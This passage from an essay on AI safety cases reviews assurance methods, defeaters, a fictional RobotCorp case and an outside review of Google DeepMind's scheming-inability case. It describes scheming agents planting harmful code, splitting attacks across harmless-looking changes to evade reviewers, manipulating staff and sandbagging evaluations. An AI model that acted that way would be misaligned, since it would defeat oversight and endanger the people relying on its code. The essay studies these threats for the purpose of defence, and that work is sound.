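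They also don't need to justify the whole life of the fleet at once. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the few aircraft in service during the first year might fly 100,000 hours in total. With the prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin, and each year of safe flying would then help justify the next. Early passengers bear more risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the first year's risk is tolerable.

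This all depends on the 95 per cent, which comes from people who know why the system works. Nobody knows this about a large language model, because training produces its internal workings and no engineer designs them piece by piece. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers who use AI cannot rely mainly on avoiding faults, and should plan for the AI component to fail.

### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "dependability" perspective, and it relies on guards like the autopilot's. They contrast it with the "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers try to make the AI component itself safe through training, fine-tuning and tests. The dependability approach resembles one that engineers developed years ago for using bought-in software of uncertain origin in critical systems.

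In an invented example, a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, but an ordinary program blocks any refund above £100 and any that would take the day's total above £1,000. The shop can then lose at most £1,000 a day through refunds, whatever the model does. The engineers have to establish only that the program works and that the model can't bypass it, which is far easier than predicting what the model will say to every customer.

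In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby summarise their advice as a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and favour the second. They want policymakers to require external monitoring, independent layers of protection and ways for a system to fail safely, at least in high-risk applications. They also want developers to give the companies that build on their models the means to add outside checks.

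This advice is hardest to apply to a general-purpose model. The surrounding system can restrict what the model does through its tools, such as which files it opens or how much money it moves. Ordinary software can also check some of the model's output, such as a delivery schedule that must meet stated limits. But Bloomfield and Rushby admit that for much office work and research, it is hard to specify or check for a correct answer. They add that a system's capabilities may lead to harm even when nothing fails. A model that gives an accurate answer to someone planning a biological weapon has done what the user asked, and no simple guard could recognise the danger. If the developer has published the model's weights, users can run it without any guard at all.

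Bloomfield and Rushby expect society to deal with some of these harms by becoming more resilient to them. That may work for a flood of misleading posts, but they accept that it does not address irreversible harms. In their 2025 paper, they nevertheless tell developers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI". This goes further than their argument supports, because safety depends partly on the model's own behaviour where no outside check is reliable. In their longer report, they are more moderate and say that many systems need both approaches.

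### Does an inability argument need a failure rate?

A defender of inability arguments could reply that this arithmetic applies to systems that rarely fail, not to models that lack an ability. An autopilot usually works, so engineers need an enormous number of tests to catch its rare failures. The developer of a weak model, however, claims that it cannot do something at all. If someone claims not to speak Hungarian, a few minutes of conversation are fairly good evidence. Similarly, a few dozen well-chosen tasks might show that a model is far from being able to attack a power station.

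This is a good reply when the model is far below the level that matters. The main uncertainty is then whether the developer chose the right tasks and got the model to do its best, and a larger sample would help with neither. The reply weakens as models improve, because they may occasionally succeed at tasks they usually fail. A hundred failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who could make 200 independent attempts and easily tell which had worked would almost certainly succeed at least once.

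The reply also doesn't cover safety cases for models that do have the dangerous skill. For those models, the developer relies on filters, monitoring and training to stop misuse, and each can fail at some rate. A limit on how often they fail is then the right kind of claim, so the assumptions behind the formula matter again.

### Judgement without numbers

AI developers can also reply that older industries accept judgements they cannot quantify. The committee behind aviation's software guidance considered numerical limits on software errors but left them out because no available method gave estimates it could trust. The industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, its writers accept that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. It seems unfair to require a measured failure rate for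 a chatbot if certified aircraft software does not have one.

Littlewood and Strigini did not think the aviation practice was a good answer. They paraphrased it as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove that the software achieves it, certifying the software by "some other, insufficient method". By 2011 they complained that people were citing their own argument to defend the practice. They still thought that engineers should state their uncertainty as a probability, even when it shows little ground for confidence. Other practitioners, whom they say they respect, oppose using probabilities for design faults and regard the figures as a temptation to self-delusion.

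The sceptics have some evidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposed methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. Most used Bayesian networks or Dempster–Shafer theory, which treats doubt and disbelief separately. The two NASA researchers made small changes to the proposers' own worked examples, and for nine of the twelve methods they got results that made no sense. They had no suitable example for the other three, so they couldn't test those.

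One common fault was that a method could hide missing or contrary evidence. In an invented example, engineers have full confidence that they have controlled 20 hazards and none that they have controlled the 21st. Their average confidence is 95 per cent, although the 21st hazard could kill someone. Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence for the methods. One team had compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students, and another had asked 21 safety experts whether they thought its method would help. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

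This finding is a good reason for AI developers not to attach a precise percentage to a whole safety case. It doesn't excuse weak evidence, because the doubts behind an unreliable number can still be real. Aviation's unquantified judgements also rest on design knowledge and long experience, which the developer of a new language model lacks.

### Measuring confidence in an AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), a team at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, tried to find out what such a number would look like for frontier AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, they applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. In this method, the developer builds the argument for safety, searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. No one may calculate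 a probability before that decision.

The team concentrated on the branch about novel attacks and wrote a hypothetical version of the argument that Feakins and colleagues later complained was missing. In it, the developer would detect any novel attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more, and take the model offline within another, for a total of seven days. Each of these three claims has its own evidence and a side-claim, for example that a rehearsal of the shutdown resembles a real one. Another side-claim is that the three steps follow one another without delay. The argument therefore has seven elements, all of which must hold.

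If the seven elements are independent, the probability that all of them hold is the product of their separate probabilities. To have 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each element, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each element and gives nearly the same answer, because seven doubts of 0.7 per cent total about 5 per cent. With lower values that Barrett and colleagues chose for illustration, such as 60 per cent for the evidence on detection, the product was 20 per cent and the cautious method gave zero confidence.

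They doubt that a developer could reach 99.3 per cent confidence in claims like these, some of which are forecasts about people, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable model within a day. The seven elements are also a small part of the safety case, and each element needs a higher level of confidence as more are added to the argument.

Part of this result comes from the method. The three steps may share staff and a budget, so they may not be independent. A careful author who states more assumptions also gets a lower total than one who leaves them unstated, and neither calculation raises the total for a second, separate line of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using the figures only to compare arguments or to see where more work would help, and Barrett and colleagues agree.

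Their way of obtaining the probabilities is more doubtful. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, each assigned a role such as economist or futurist. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the copies were better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that events they rated 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated and still be poor at predicting which events will happen.

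The copies then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template. They gave seven a 62 to 73 per cent chance of being valid, including the worry that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. The eighth, that a model might scheme to resist fine-tuning, got 19 per cent. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as a strength. However, 50 copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The model's knowledge cutoff was also October 2023, before the findings on test recognition.

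Even 95 per cent confidence would be too little for the strictest claims in the AI literature. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10 million a year. If the argument for that claim had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the true chance of catastrophe in that case were 1 in 1,000 a year (an invented figure), the overall chance would be about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is about 500 times the claimed limit, and nearly all of it would come from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

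Barrett and colleagues still recommend the method, because looking for the numbers exposed weak points in the argument. They think the developer and the regulator can realistically aim for a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of how carefully the developer has dealt with them. They also recommend that people outside the company try to find flaws in the safety case.

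## Defeaters that are listed but not resolved

Safety engineers complain that AI safety cases name defeaters mainly as illustrations and leave them unanswered, when finding flaws is useful only if somebody then deals with them. Engineers in other fields have methods for working through defeaters one at a time, and one team has published the results for a large conventional system.

### Removing doubts one at a time

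In eliminative argumentation, engineers gain confidence in a claim by looking for specific reasons to doubt it and removing them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set out the method in 2015. Engineers draw each doubt as a box in the diagram, often starting with the word "unless", and attach it to the part of the argument it threatens. There are three kinds, shown here with the dough mixer:

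- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Lifting the lid cuts the motor, unless a baker has taped the switch down.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The switch worked 1,000 times, unless the test rig missed some failures.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why sound evidence may not support the claim. The switch did work 1,000 times, but on a new machine with no flour in it.

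BlackBerry QNX, which sells software for cars and other safety-critical products, reports that the method makes confirmation bias useful by asking the engineer to argue that the system is unsafe. The company is describing its own practice, but its reasoning is close to Leveson's.

The number of doubts removed is a poor measure of safety, because a single remaining doubt may be serious and engineers can't count the doubts nobody has thought of.

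### The demands of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, made this work a required part of the safety case. They want engineers to record every defeater together with what they did about it, much as they already keep a log of hazards. The engineers have three options:

- They can refute the defeater. If they time the hook in an empty bowl and it stops in 0.5 seconds, it is still faster than the quickest hand.
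- They can change the system or the case. They might seal the switch against flour, or claim only that the mixer is safe with a monthly service.
- They can accept the doubt as a residual risk and give reasons. The owner might accept that a trained baker could still tape the switch down, because the manager checks it every morning.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a case "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. The case may still contain doubts if the engineers have examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. A doubt that somebody wrote down but did not resolve does not meet this standard, although it may look the same in a list as one that does.

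They also want each step of the argument to be deductive where possible, so that the lower claims guarantee the one above. For the mixer, that means finding evidence for the side-claim that there is no third hazard. If the engineers can't yet supply the missing piece, they can add an unsupported side-claim that amounts to "something missing here", so that nobody forgets the gap.

Evidence has to meet a similar standard. It is not enough that the evidence fits the claim, because it may fit the opposite just as well. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false:

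[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. As an invented example, suppose a model with no hacking skill has a 95 per cent chance of a low score on a hacking test, while a skilled model has a 60 per cent chance because the testers prompt it badly. The measure is then 0.35/1.55, or about 0.23, so a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. If better prompting cuts the skilled model's chance of a low score to 5 per cent, the measure rises to 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "high" or "low" to numbers, but an engineer making the comparison still has to consider how likely a skilled model is to score low.

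Sometimes engineers can resolve a defeater just by rewording the claim. In their main example, a tester reports that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The engineers therefore change the claim to N successive tests without failure and no other failures, and check whether the test report supports it.

### Arguing that the claim is false

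A counter-case is an argument that the top-level claim is false. For the mixer, the counter-case would be that the machine is not safe enough for this bakery, and the evidence might be a switch that stuck after a month in flour. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write the counter-case, since it may think of defeaters that the authors missed. This team needs to find only one strong defeater, while the authors have to deal with all of them.

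The second team can begin by trying to show that the defeaters the authors say they have resolved are still unresolved, and by searching each claim in the original argument for new ones. A team that ignores the original argument may raise irrelevant objections.

A successful counter-case shows more than most successful defeaters do, because it must include evidence of danger. An undercutting defeater shows only that the argument fails to establish its claim, which may still be true. A counter-case can therefore help a reviewer tell a badly argued case from a dangerous system. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that engineers had yet to evaluate how useful the method is, and outside reviewers have since tried it on a Google DeepMind safety case.

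### A worked example at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sends two beams of particles in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring called the Large Hadron Collider. A single beam has about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a beam that strays can badly damage the machine. About 4,000 monitors watch for stray particles. If they detect too many, a protection system has to divert both beams into a block of graphite within 400 millionths of a second.

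A doctoral student and engineers from the Canadian firm Critical Systems Labs wrote an eliminative argument for this protection system. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) reports that the argument has 506 nodes, including 146 claims, 70 items of evidence and 105 defeaters. Its top-level claim is about damage to the machine, not injury to people.

One claim is that the order to dump the beams will arrive within 100 millionths of a second. Four defeaters describe faults that could block or delay the order, such as damage to the line that carries it. The design already deals with such damage, because the line carries a continuous "carry on" signal and the system dumps the beams if damage stops that signal.

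Other defeaters revealed connections between parts of the system. The engineers claimed that certain absorbers could withstand the heat of a stray beam, unless its particles were packed unusually densely. The absorbers can't prevent that, so the engineers had to address it in the branch of the argument about the monitors. The argument had six such links between branches, all beneath defeaters.

Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the work. They accepted all 102 defeaters that the team had classed as relevant. They also reinstated two that the team had dismissed, turned three claims into defeaters and added a new one. The team had therefore identified 102 of the 108 relevant defeaters, or 94 per cent. The case took about 92 working days, a small fraction of the ten years it took to build the collider.

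That 94 per cent is probably too high, because the experts commented on the team's list without first writing their own. The CERN reviewers were also co-authors of the paper. The machine was already running, so its documents contained most of the answers. Viger and colleagues report changes to the argument but none to the machine.

Ten defeaters still had no full answer after the review. In *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier report on the same project, Millet, Diemert and colleagues write that ten defeaters "expose unmitigated risks". Viger and colleagues make the much weaker claim that the public documents did not cover them in detail. Neither account names anyone who accepted these risks. Even this example therefore falls slightly short of what Assurance 2.0 requires, although readers can check the answers to about nine in ten of its defeaters.

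### The cyber template's eight defeaters

Goemans and colleagues attach eight defeaters to their 2024 template for cyberattack risks and suggest at least a partial remedy for six. For example, developers may not know about some methods of attack because governments keep them secret, so they recommend working with national cybersecurity authorities. They offer no remedy for the other two, slow monitoring and reluctance to withdraw a model, which are both in the branch on novel attacks. They write that a comprehensive safety case should include mitigations for both.

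The suggested remedies are also unfinished. One defeater is that a hostile state could train the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities and make it more capable than the developer's testers did. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively but do not say how conservatively. A developer could train the model on increasing amounts of such data, measure how fast its score rises, and leave enough margin below the threshold for an attacker with much more data. If there wasn't enough margin, the developer could keep the model's weights private and refuse to let customers train it on hacking.

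A template can't contain these results because it isn't about any particular model. Critics are right that the defeaters are illustrative, but Goemans and colleagues never claimed otherwise. They acknowledge these limits and ask for research on a more systematic approach that would also rank defeaters by importance.

### A fictional robot company

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which presents a case for a specific but imaginary company. Most of them belong to the Arcadia Impact taskforce that produced the 2025 study of confidence. They worry that a company in a hurry could use AI to write a tidy safety case that nobody there understands.

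They therefore ask for two further documents. The first, an "understanding basis", explains why the argument holds together, how evidence connects it to fact, and which simplifications are "true enough" to rely on. The second is a "personal understanding statement", in which the decision-maker states what they understand, what they don't, and whether the decision depends on the gaps. An expert might test that understanding by planting an error in the safety case and asking the decision-maker to find it. The team has designed such tests but has not yet tried them.

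RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people, wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software. The main danger in the study is scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues its own aims and plants harmful code. The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products.

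Defeaters changed this case a good deal. RobotCorp first planned to use the agent throughout the company and rely on Google DeepMind's argument that the model could not scheme. When the team found defeaters it couldn't answer, it restricted the agent to product code, put physical limits on the robots, and added several checks on each code change. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safety work.

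Some of the smaller repairs are convincing on paper. One defeater was that an update might make the agent more capable during the three months. The team answers that after any update the agent can propose code but can't add it to the product until the company has repeated its tests. Another defeater was that harmful code might already be in robots that customers have bought. The team concedes that shutting down the agent would not help there, so it relies on the earlier checks, the physical limits and, if necessary, a recall, and records what is left as residual risk.

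Other repairs mostly move the doubt to another part of the argument. The original case assumed that human reviewers could catch a scheming agent. Four defeaters challenged this assumption, one of them being that the agent could spread an attack over several harmless-looking changes. The team dropped the assumption and marked all four as "cancelled", but a spread-out attack is still a reason to doubt the case. The new argument relies on tools that examine the agent's changes together, which the team admits has no standard precedent, and all the evidence for the code checks is still "to be gathered".

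The team's main table lists 18 defeaters, one marked as superseded and the other 17 unresolved to some degree. Eleven of the 17 concern the inability argument, which the team kept as extra support but intends to delete. Deleting it would remove those eleven from the list but would not make the robots safer.

### Where does 1 in 10,000 come from?

One of the 17 defeaters is that the team has neither derived the target of 1 in 10,000 nor assessed how much confidence to place in it. The calculations below show what it would take to resolve it. The numbers of people, attempts and successes are invented.

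RobotCorp would first need to explain why a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm is low enough. If it renewed the claim every three months, the chance could reach about 1 in 2,500 over a year. If the harm is one death and 1,000 people work beside the robots, the average person's risk is about 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is below the 1 in a million at which British nuclear inspectors stop pressing for improvements. With only 100 people, it is 1 in 250,000, which is above that level. The company therefore has to count the people exposed, and someone with the authority to accept the result has to do so.

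The allowances for the branches must then add up to the target. The team allots half of the target to harm from malicious people and a quarter each to mistakes and scheming, so scheming gets 1 in 40,000. Scheming can cause harm through the product code or through the agent's direct actions on the company's own systems. The team says it has not yet divided the allowance between these two routes, but it already claims 1 in 40,000 for product code alone, which leaves nothing for direct actions. If it gave 1 in 50,000 to product code and 1 in 200,000 to direct actions, the total would be 1 in 40,000.

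RobotCorp could now work out how good its controls have to be. Suppose the agent makes one attempt to plant harmful code during the three months, and the physical limits on the robots prevent harm in 99 cases out of 100. The code checks could then miss no more than 1 attempt in 500 if the risk of harm is to stay below 1 in 50,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,500 test attacks, all of them caught. The test attacks would also have to be as clever as the agent's own, and the code checks and the physical limits would have to fail independently.

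The confidence assessment would come last. A 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, with a 1 in 100 chance of harm in that case, would add 1 in 2,000 to the total, five times the whole target.

The team rates this defeater "moderate". That seems too low for a deployment decision, because the standard for the code checks depends on the target, and the team has so far written that standard only as the letter E. The rating is more reasonable for a funding decision, since the company could spend some of the money on working out the answer.

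### Replies to the complaint

Barrett and colleagues write that an open defeater should not count as evidence that the case will fail, because it shows where the case needs more evidence or argument. That is right for a draft, and they don't claim that the agent is safe to deploy yet. If reviewers treated every open entry as a failure, authors would have a reason to list fewer. But an open defeater still means the case does not yet support its top-level claim, and listing it is useful only if someone has to act on it before the system goes into service. For example, BAE Systems marked the Nimrod's fire hazard as unfinished, but the aircraft kept flying.

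The RobotCorp team redesigned its imaginary system several times, so another possible defense, that a hypothetical system has nothing to change, is only partly true. But the team couldn't find out whether the new controls worked, and it didn't have to pay for them, as a real company would have to pay for a second reviewer's time. The team acknowledges that it did not compare the cost of the controls with the benefit of faster programming.

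Comparing RobotCorp's 17 unresolved defeaters out of 18 with CERN's ten out of 105 would be unfair, because the CERN diagram includes many faults that the designers had fixed years before, while RobotCorp's table lists mostly problems that remain. But the complaint still holds for both AI exercises in that neither includes a defeater closed with new test results from a real system. A developer writing about its own model would have less excuse, because it could run the tests.

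A customer can't resolve some defeaters alone. For example, RobotCorp can't easily tell whether Gemini 2.5 hides its abilities in tests, so it would have to ask the developer. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, stating the conditions under which the case holds and the known ways the model fails. They point out that makers of car and railway parts already provide something similar.

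### Making the work routine

A scheming agent is somewhat like a disloyal employee, so Barrett and colleagues compared their safety case with advice on such employees from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They found some new defeaters this way, because their case did not consider an agent that manipulates staff or one that helps an outsider get into the company's systems. They also tested whether four simplifications were true enough to rely on. None were, and they recorded three of them as defeaters.

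Someone also has to keep track of the defeaters that are found. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this, modelled partly on the "model cards" that describe AI models. The researchers, at Iowa State University, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater, arranged under six questions. The table applies these to RobotCorp's entry on the 1 in 10,000 target.

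| Question | What the card records | RobotCorp's entry |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The defeater and how someone found it | No derivation and no confidence assessment; nothing on how anyone found this |
| When? | What brought it to light, and in which version of the system | Blank |
| Who? | The background of the people or tools that contributed | Blank |
| Why? | The reasoning, the assumptions and the severity | "Moderate", without reasons |
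| Where? | The part of the system and the conditions it applies to | The top-level claim |
| How? | The remedy and its limits, the remaining risk and the current status | "Open", with no remedy |

The blanks in a card like this show that nobody is responsible for resolving the defeater, although the card would not have resolved it. Gohar and colleagues also want the card to preserve rejected objections, so that later reviewers can see why they were rejected. They applied the cards to two systems but left tests with users to future work, so it is unknown whether engineers who fill in the cards resolve more defeaters.

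Language models may help engineers find defeaters. Viger and colleagues summarise a related study in which models suggested defeaters for six safety cases, including the one for CERN. The suggestions were relevant, practitioners found them helpful, and engineers who used them identified a broader range of doubts. Other groups found that models produce defeaters similar to those people had already found, which is less useful than producing new ones. The summary gives no figures for any of these results. When another team asked a model to reproduce three fragments of real safety arguments, it had only "moderate" success.

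Viger and colleagues argue that a model's tendency to make things up matters less when the model suggests defeaters than when it writes the argument. This seems right, because an invented defeater takes up some of a reviewer's time, while invented evidence could hide a danger. But a model can produce hundreds of plausible defeaters, and the reviewer may miss the serious one among them. A model that helps to examine its own safety case might also leave out hazards. The RobotCorp team lists this possibility and bars the agent from working on the safety case for that reason. A company could use another developer's model instead, though that model might share some of the same blind spots.

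None of these results shows that a model can resolve a defeater. Resolving one usually takes a measurement, a redesign or a decision by someone accountable for the risk.

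## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in their paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Six people outside the company later spent three months looking for faults in the safety case. Their review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), is probably the fullest outside test so far of a published safety case for a frontier model.

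### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong and colleagues are concerned with scheming. They do not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro has no hidden aims of its own. They argue that it could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it had them, because it lacks abilities it would need. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing. The other is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

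- Top-level claim: the model, as the company uses it internally, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
  - Claim 1: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
    - Claim 1.1: it would need that much stealth, because people under the company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the company would oversee the model at least as well. Evidence: "threat modelling and examples".
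    - Claim 1.2: it would need basic situational awareness. Evidence: expert consensus.
  - Claim 2: the model lacks at least one of the two abilities.
    - Claim 2.1: it lacks top human-level stealth. Evidence: it does worse than humans on five stealth tests.
    - Claim 2.2: it lacks basic situational awareness. Evidence: it does badly on eleven tests of that ability.

If the model needs both abilities to succeed, showing that it lacks either one is enough to show that it cannot succeed.

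The harm could come from sabotage of computer code, research or people's decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of the tests. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can close tickets faster by breaking the rules, but it loses points if a spot check catches it. In one situational awareness test, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time. The model can finish the task only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

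Phuong and colleagues listed about ten defeaters themselves. Several concern oversight. A model might act faster than people can follow, have skills they cannot follow, or get more opportunities to do harm than any employee. The company might also watch it less closely than it watches its staff, because there is too much AI-written code to check or checking costs money. Other defeaters concern the tests, which might be too hard or too specific to be good evidence about real sabotage. The model might have scored low because the testers did not bring out its full ability or because it underperformed on purpose. The human scores used for comparison were also few and noisy. Phuong and colleagues called these defeaters important but expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

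Google DeepMind's argument depends on control as well as inability, which the reviewers noticed on first reading but did not pursue. In terms of Clymer and colleagues' comparison of a model to a robber, this robber can walk but supposedly cannot pick the lock of his particular jail. The developer therefore needs evidence about the controls as well as the model, and nearly all of Google DeepMind's evidence is about the model.

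### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project, roughly four person-months in total. They followed Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, devised with Rushby. As Leveson recommends, they set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They had little contact with Google DeepMind. Phuong clarified the intended scope of the top-level claim before the project began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

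The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then examined its scope, checked each step of the argument, and worked out for themselves how the model might cause severe harm. Finally, they assessed the test results and wrote counter-cases.

The team's combined notes from the first reading covered many of the problems. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance found more of them. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been working closely with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

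### What the case leaves undefined

The reviewers could not tell what decision the safety case was for. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but the September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the thresholds for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The case might have informed the model's release or been a research exercise.

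Barrett and colleagues also found no definition of "severe harm". In a separate paper, Google DeepMind had described it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues think that until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to say what its own case covers. They drew on a New York law and British security guidance to define severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. This threshold is much lower than significant harm to humanity, which makes the top-level claim harder to defend.

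It is also unclear which system the claim is about. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers' own diagram of the system has eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that supplies the model's instructions and memory, the model's tools, and the monitors that watch it. The reviewers overstate when they say that Google DeepMind tested only one of the eleven, the language model itself, since they also describe the model in the awareness tests as an agent on a Linux computer that could read and edit files. But the tests left out much of the system, including most forms of memory that last from one session to the next.

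The company's hazard analysis is a prose description of the three kinds of sabotage. The reviewers found no log of hazards with their causes and severities, no argument that the list was complete, and no target for how rare a severe failure should be. They acknowledge that such documents may exist inside the company.

The reviewers' analysis included routes to severe harm that do not require scheming. For instance, an engineer might give a coding agent more access than it needs, and a tired colleague might approve a mistaken change that brings down services on which hospitals and airlines depend. Such accidents are a fair objection to a safety case about scheming if the reviewers understood its top-level claim correctly. The claim does not mention scheming, and they understood that Google DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm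 whatever the model's motives.

Google DeepMind did not assign a criticality level, so the reviewers estimated one from how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems it could reach, and how easily someone could stop it. They rated it high. In car making or aviation, a system with that rating would need numerical risk targets, several independent kinds of evidence and an independent assessment. The reviewers found none of these in the published case.

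### Twenty defeaters

Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters and mark ten as ones that Google DeepMind had already noted, which reflects well on Phuong and colleagues' candour. The reviewers criticise the company for neither estimating the remaining risk from those ten nor explaining why it was acceptable. They assumed that the company had accepted these risks, but could find no record of anyone doing so.

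Some of the new defeaters concern the argument's structure. One is that the safety case attaches evidence directly to the claims without an argument to connect them, the same fault that Feakins and colleagues found in the cyber template. The reviewers also object to the "or" in the second branch. They want Google DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, because either one might be enough to cause severe harm in some circumstances. For example, a model with no situational awareness might receive the information it needs in its instructions.

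The change would make the case much harder to prove. Suppose that the claim about stealth and the claim about awareness each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, independently (the figures are invented). The chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent, while the chance that at least one is wrong is 19 per cent. The dispute is mainly about whether a model needs both abilities. If it does, the company's version is logically sound and the objection to the "or" is weak.

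### Two accidents and one premise

The claim that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If they can, a model might cause such harm with no more stealth than an average employee. DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found one short paragraph. In it, DeepMind asserts that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. The reviewers call this an intuitive analogy.

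They then offered counterexamples. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, though the headline of the article they cite gives the figure as "up to" £2.3 billion. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone made a change through an approved channel without needing to hide anything, and the usual checks did not catch it.

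Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it wasn't severe by their definition. CrowdStrike's outage appears to meet the threshold, and one example is enough to refute a premise that something cannot happen.

An accident is weaker evidence about how much stealth a saboteur would need. It shows that checks sometimes miss a dangerous change, and they would presumably have missed the same change if it had been deliberate. But software companies approve enormous numbers of changes and hardly any cause a disaster, so a saboteur would have to find one that would and make it without arousing suspicion. Google DeepMind could weaken its premise to say that people under oversight very rarely cause severe harm. It would then need to say how rarely, and whether the same rate would hold for a model that writes far more code than any employee.

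The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. At the French bank Société Générale, a trader hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank billions of euros in 2008. The loss was well over $1 billion and, unlike the programmers at CrowdStrike, the trader was deceiving his supervisors. Whether his stealth was "top human-level" is still debatable, because neither Google DeepMind nor the reviewers define the term precisely.

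The safety case cites two works by AI safety researchers for the other half of the premise, that a model would need situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues accept that these works support the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but found nothing in them that establishes how much. One of the works also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers score it. Those failures are relevant to the broad top-level claim, but they do not show that a model could scheme without awareness.

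### Narrow claims and broad claims

Two of the reviewers judged how strongly the test results supported each claim, using the comparison of likelihoods that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They gave verbal ratings because they thought probabilities would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

| Claim | How strongly the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderately |
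| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderately |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderately |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

The ratings are lower for claims about what the model could do in use than for claims about the tests themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail the tests if it lacked situational awareness, but it might also fail them because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly, or because the awareness that matters builds up over many sessions, which these tests hardly cover.

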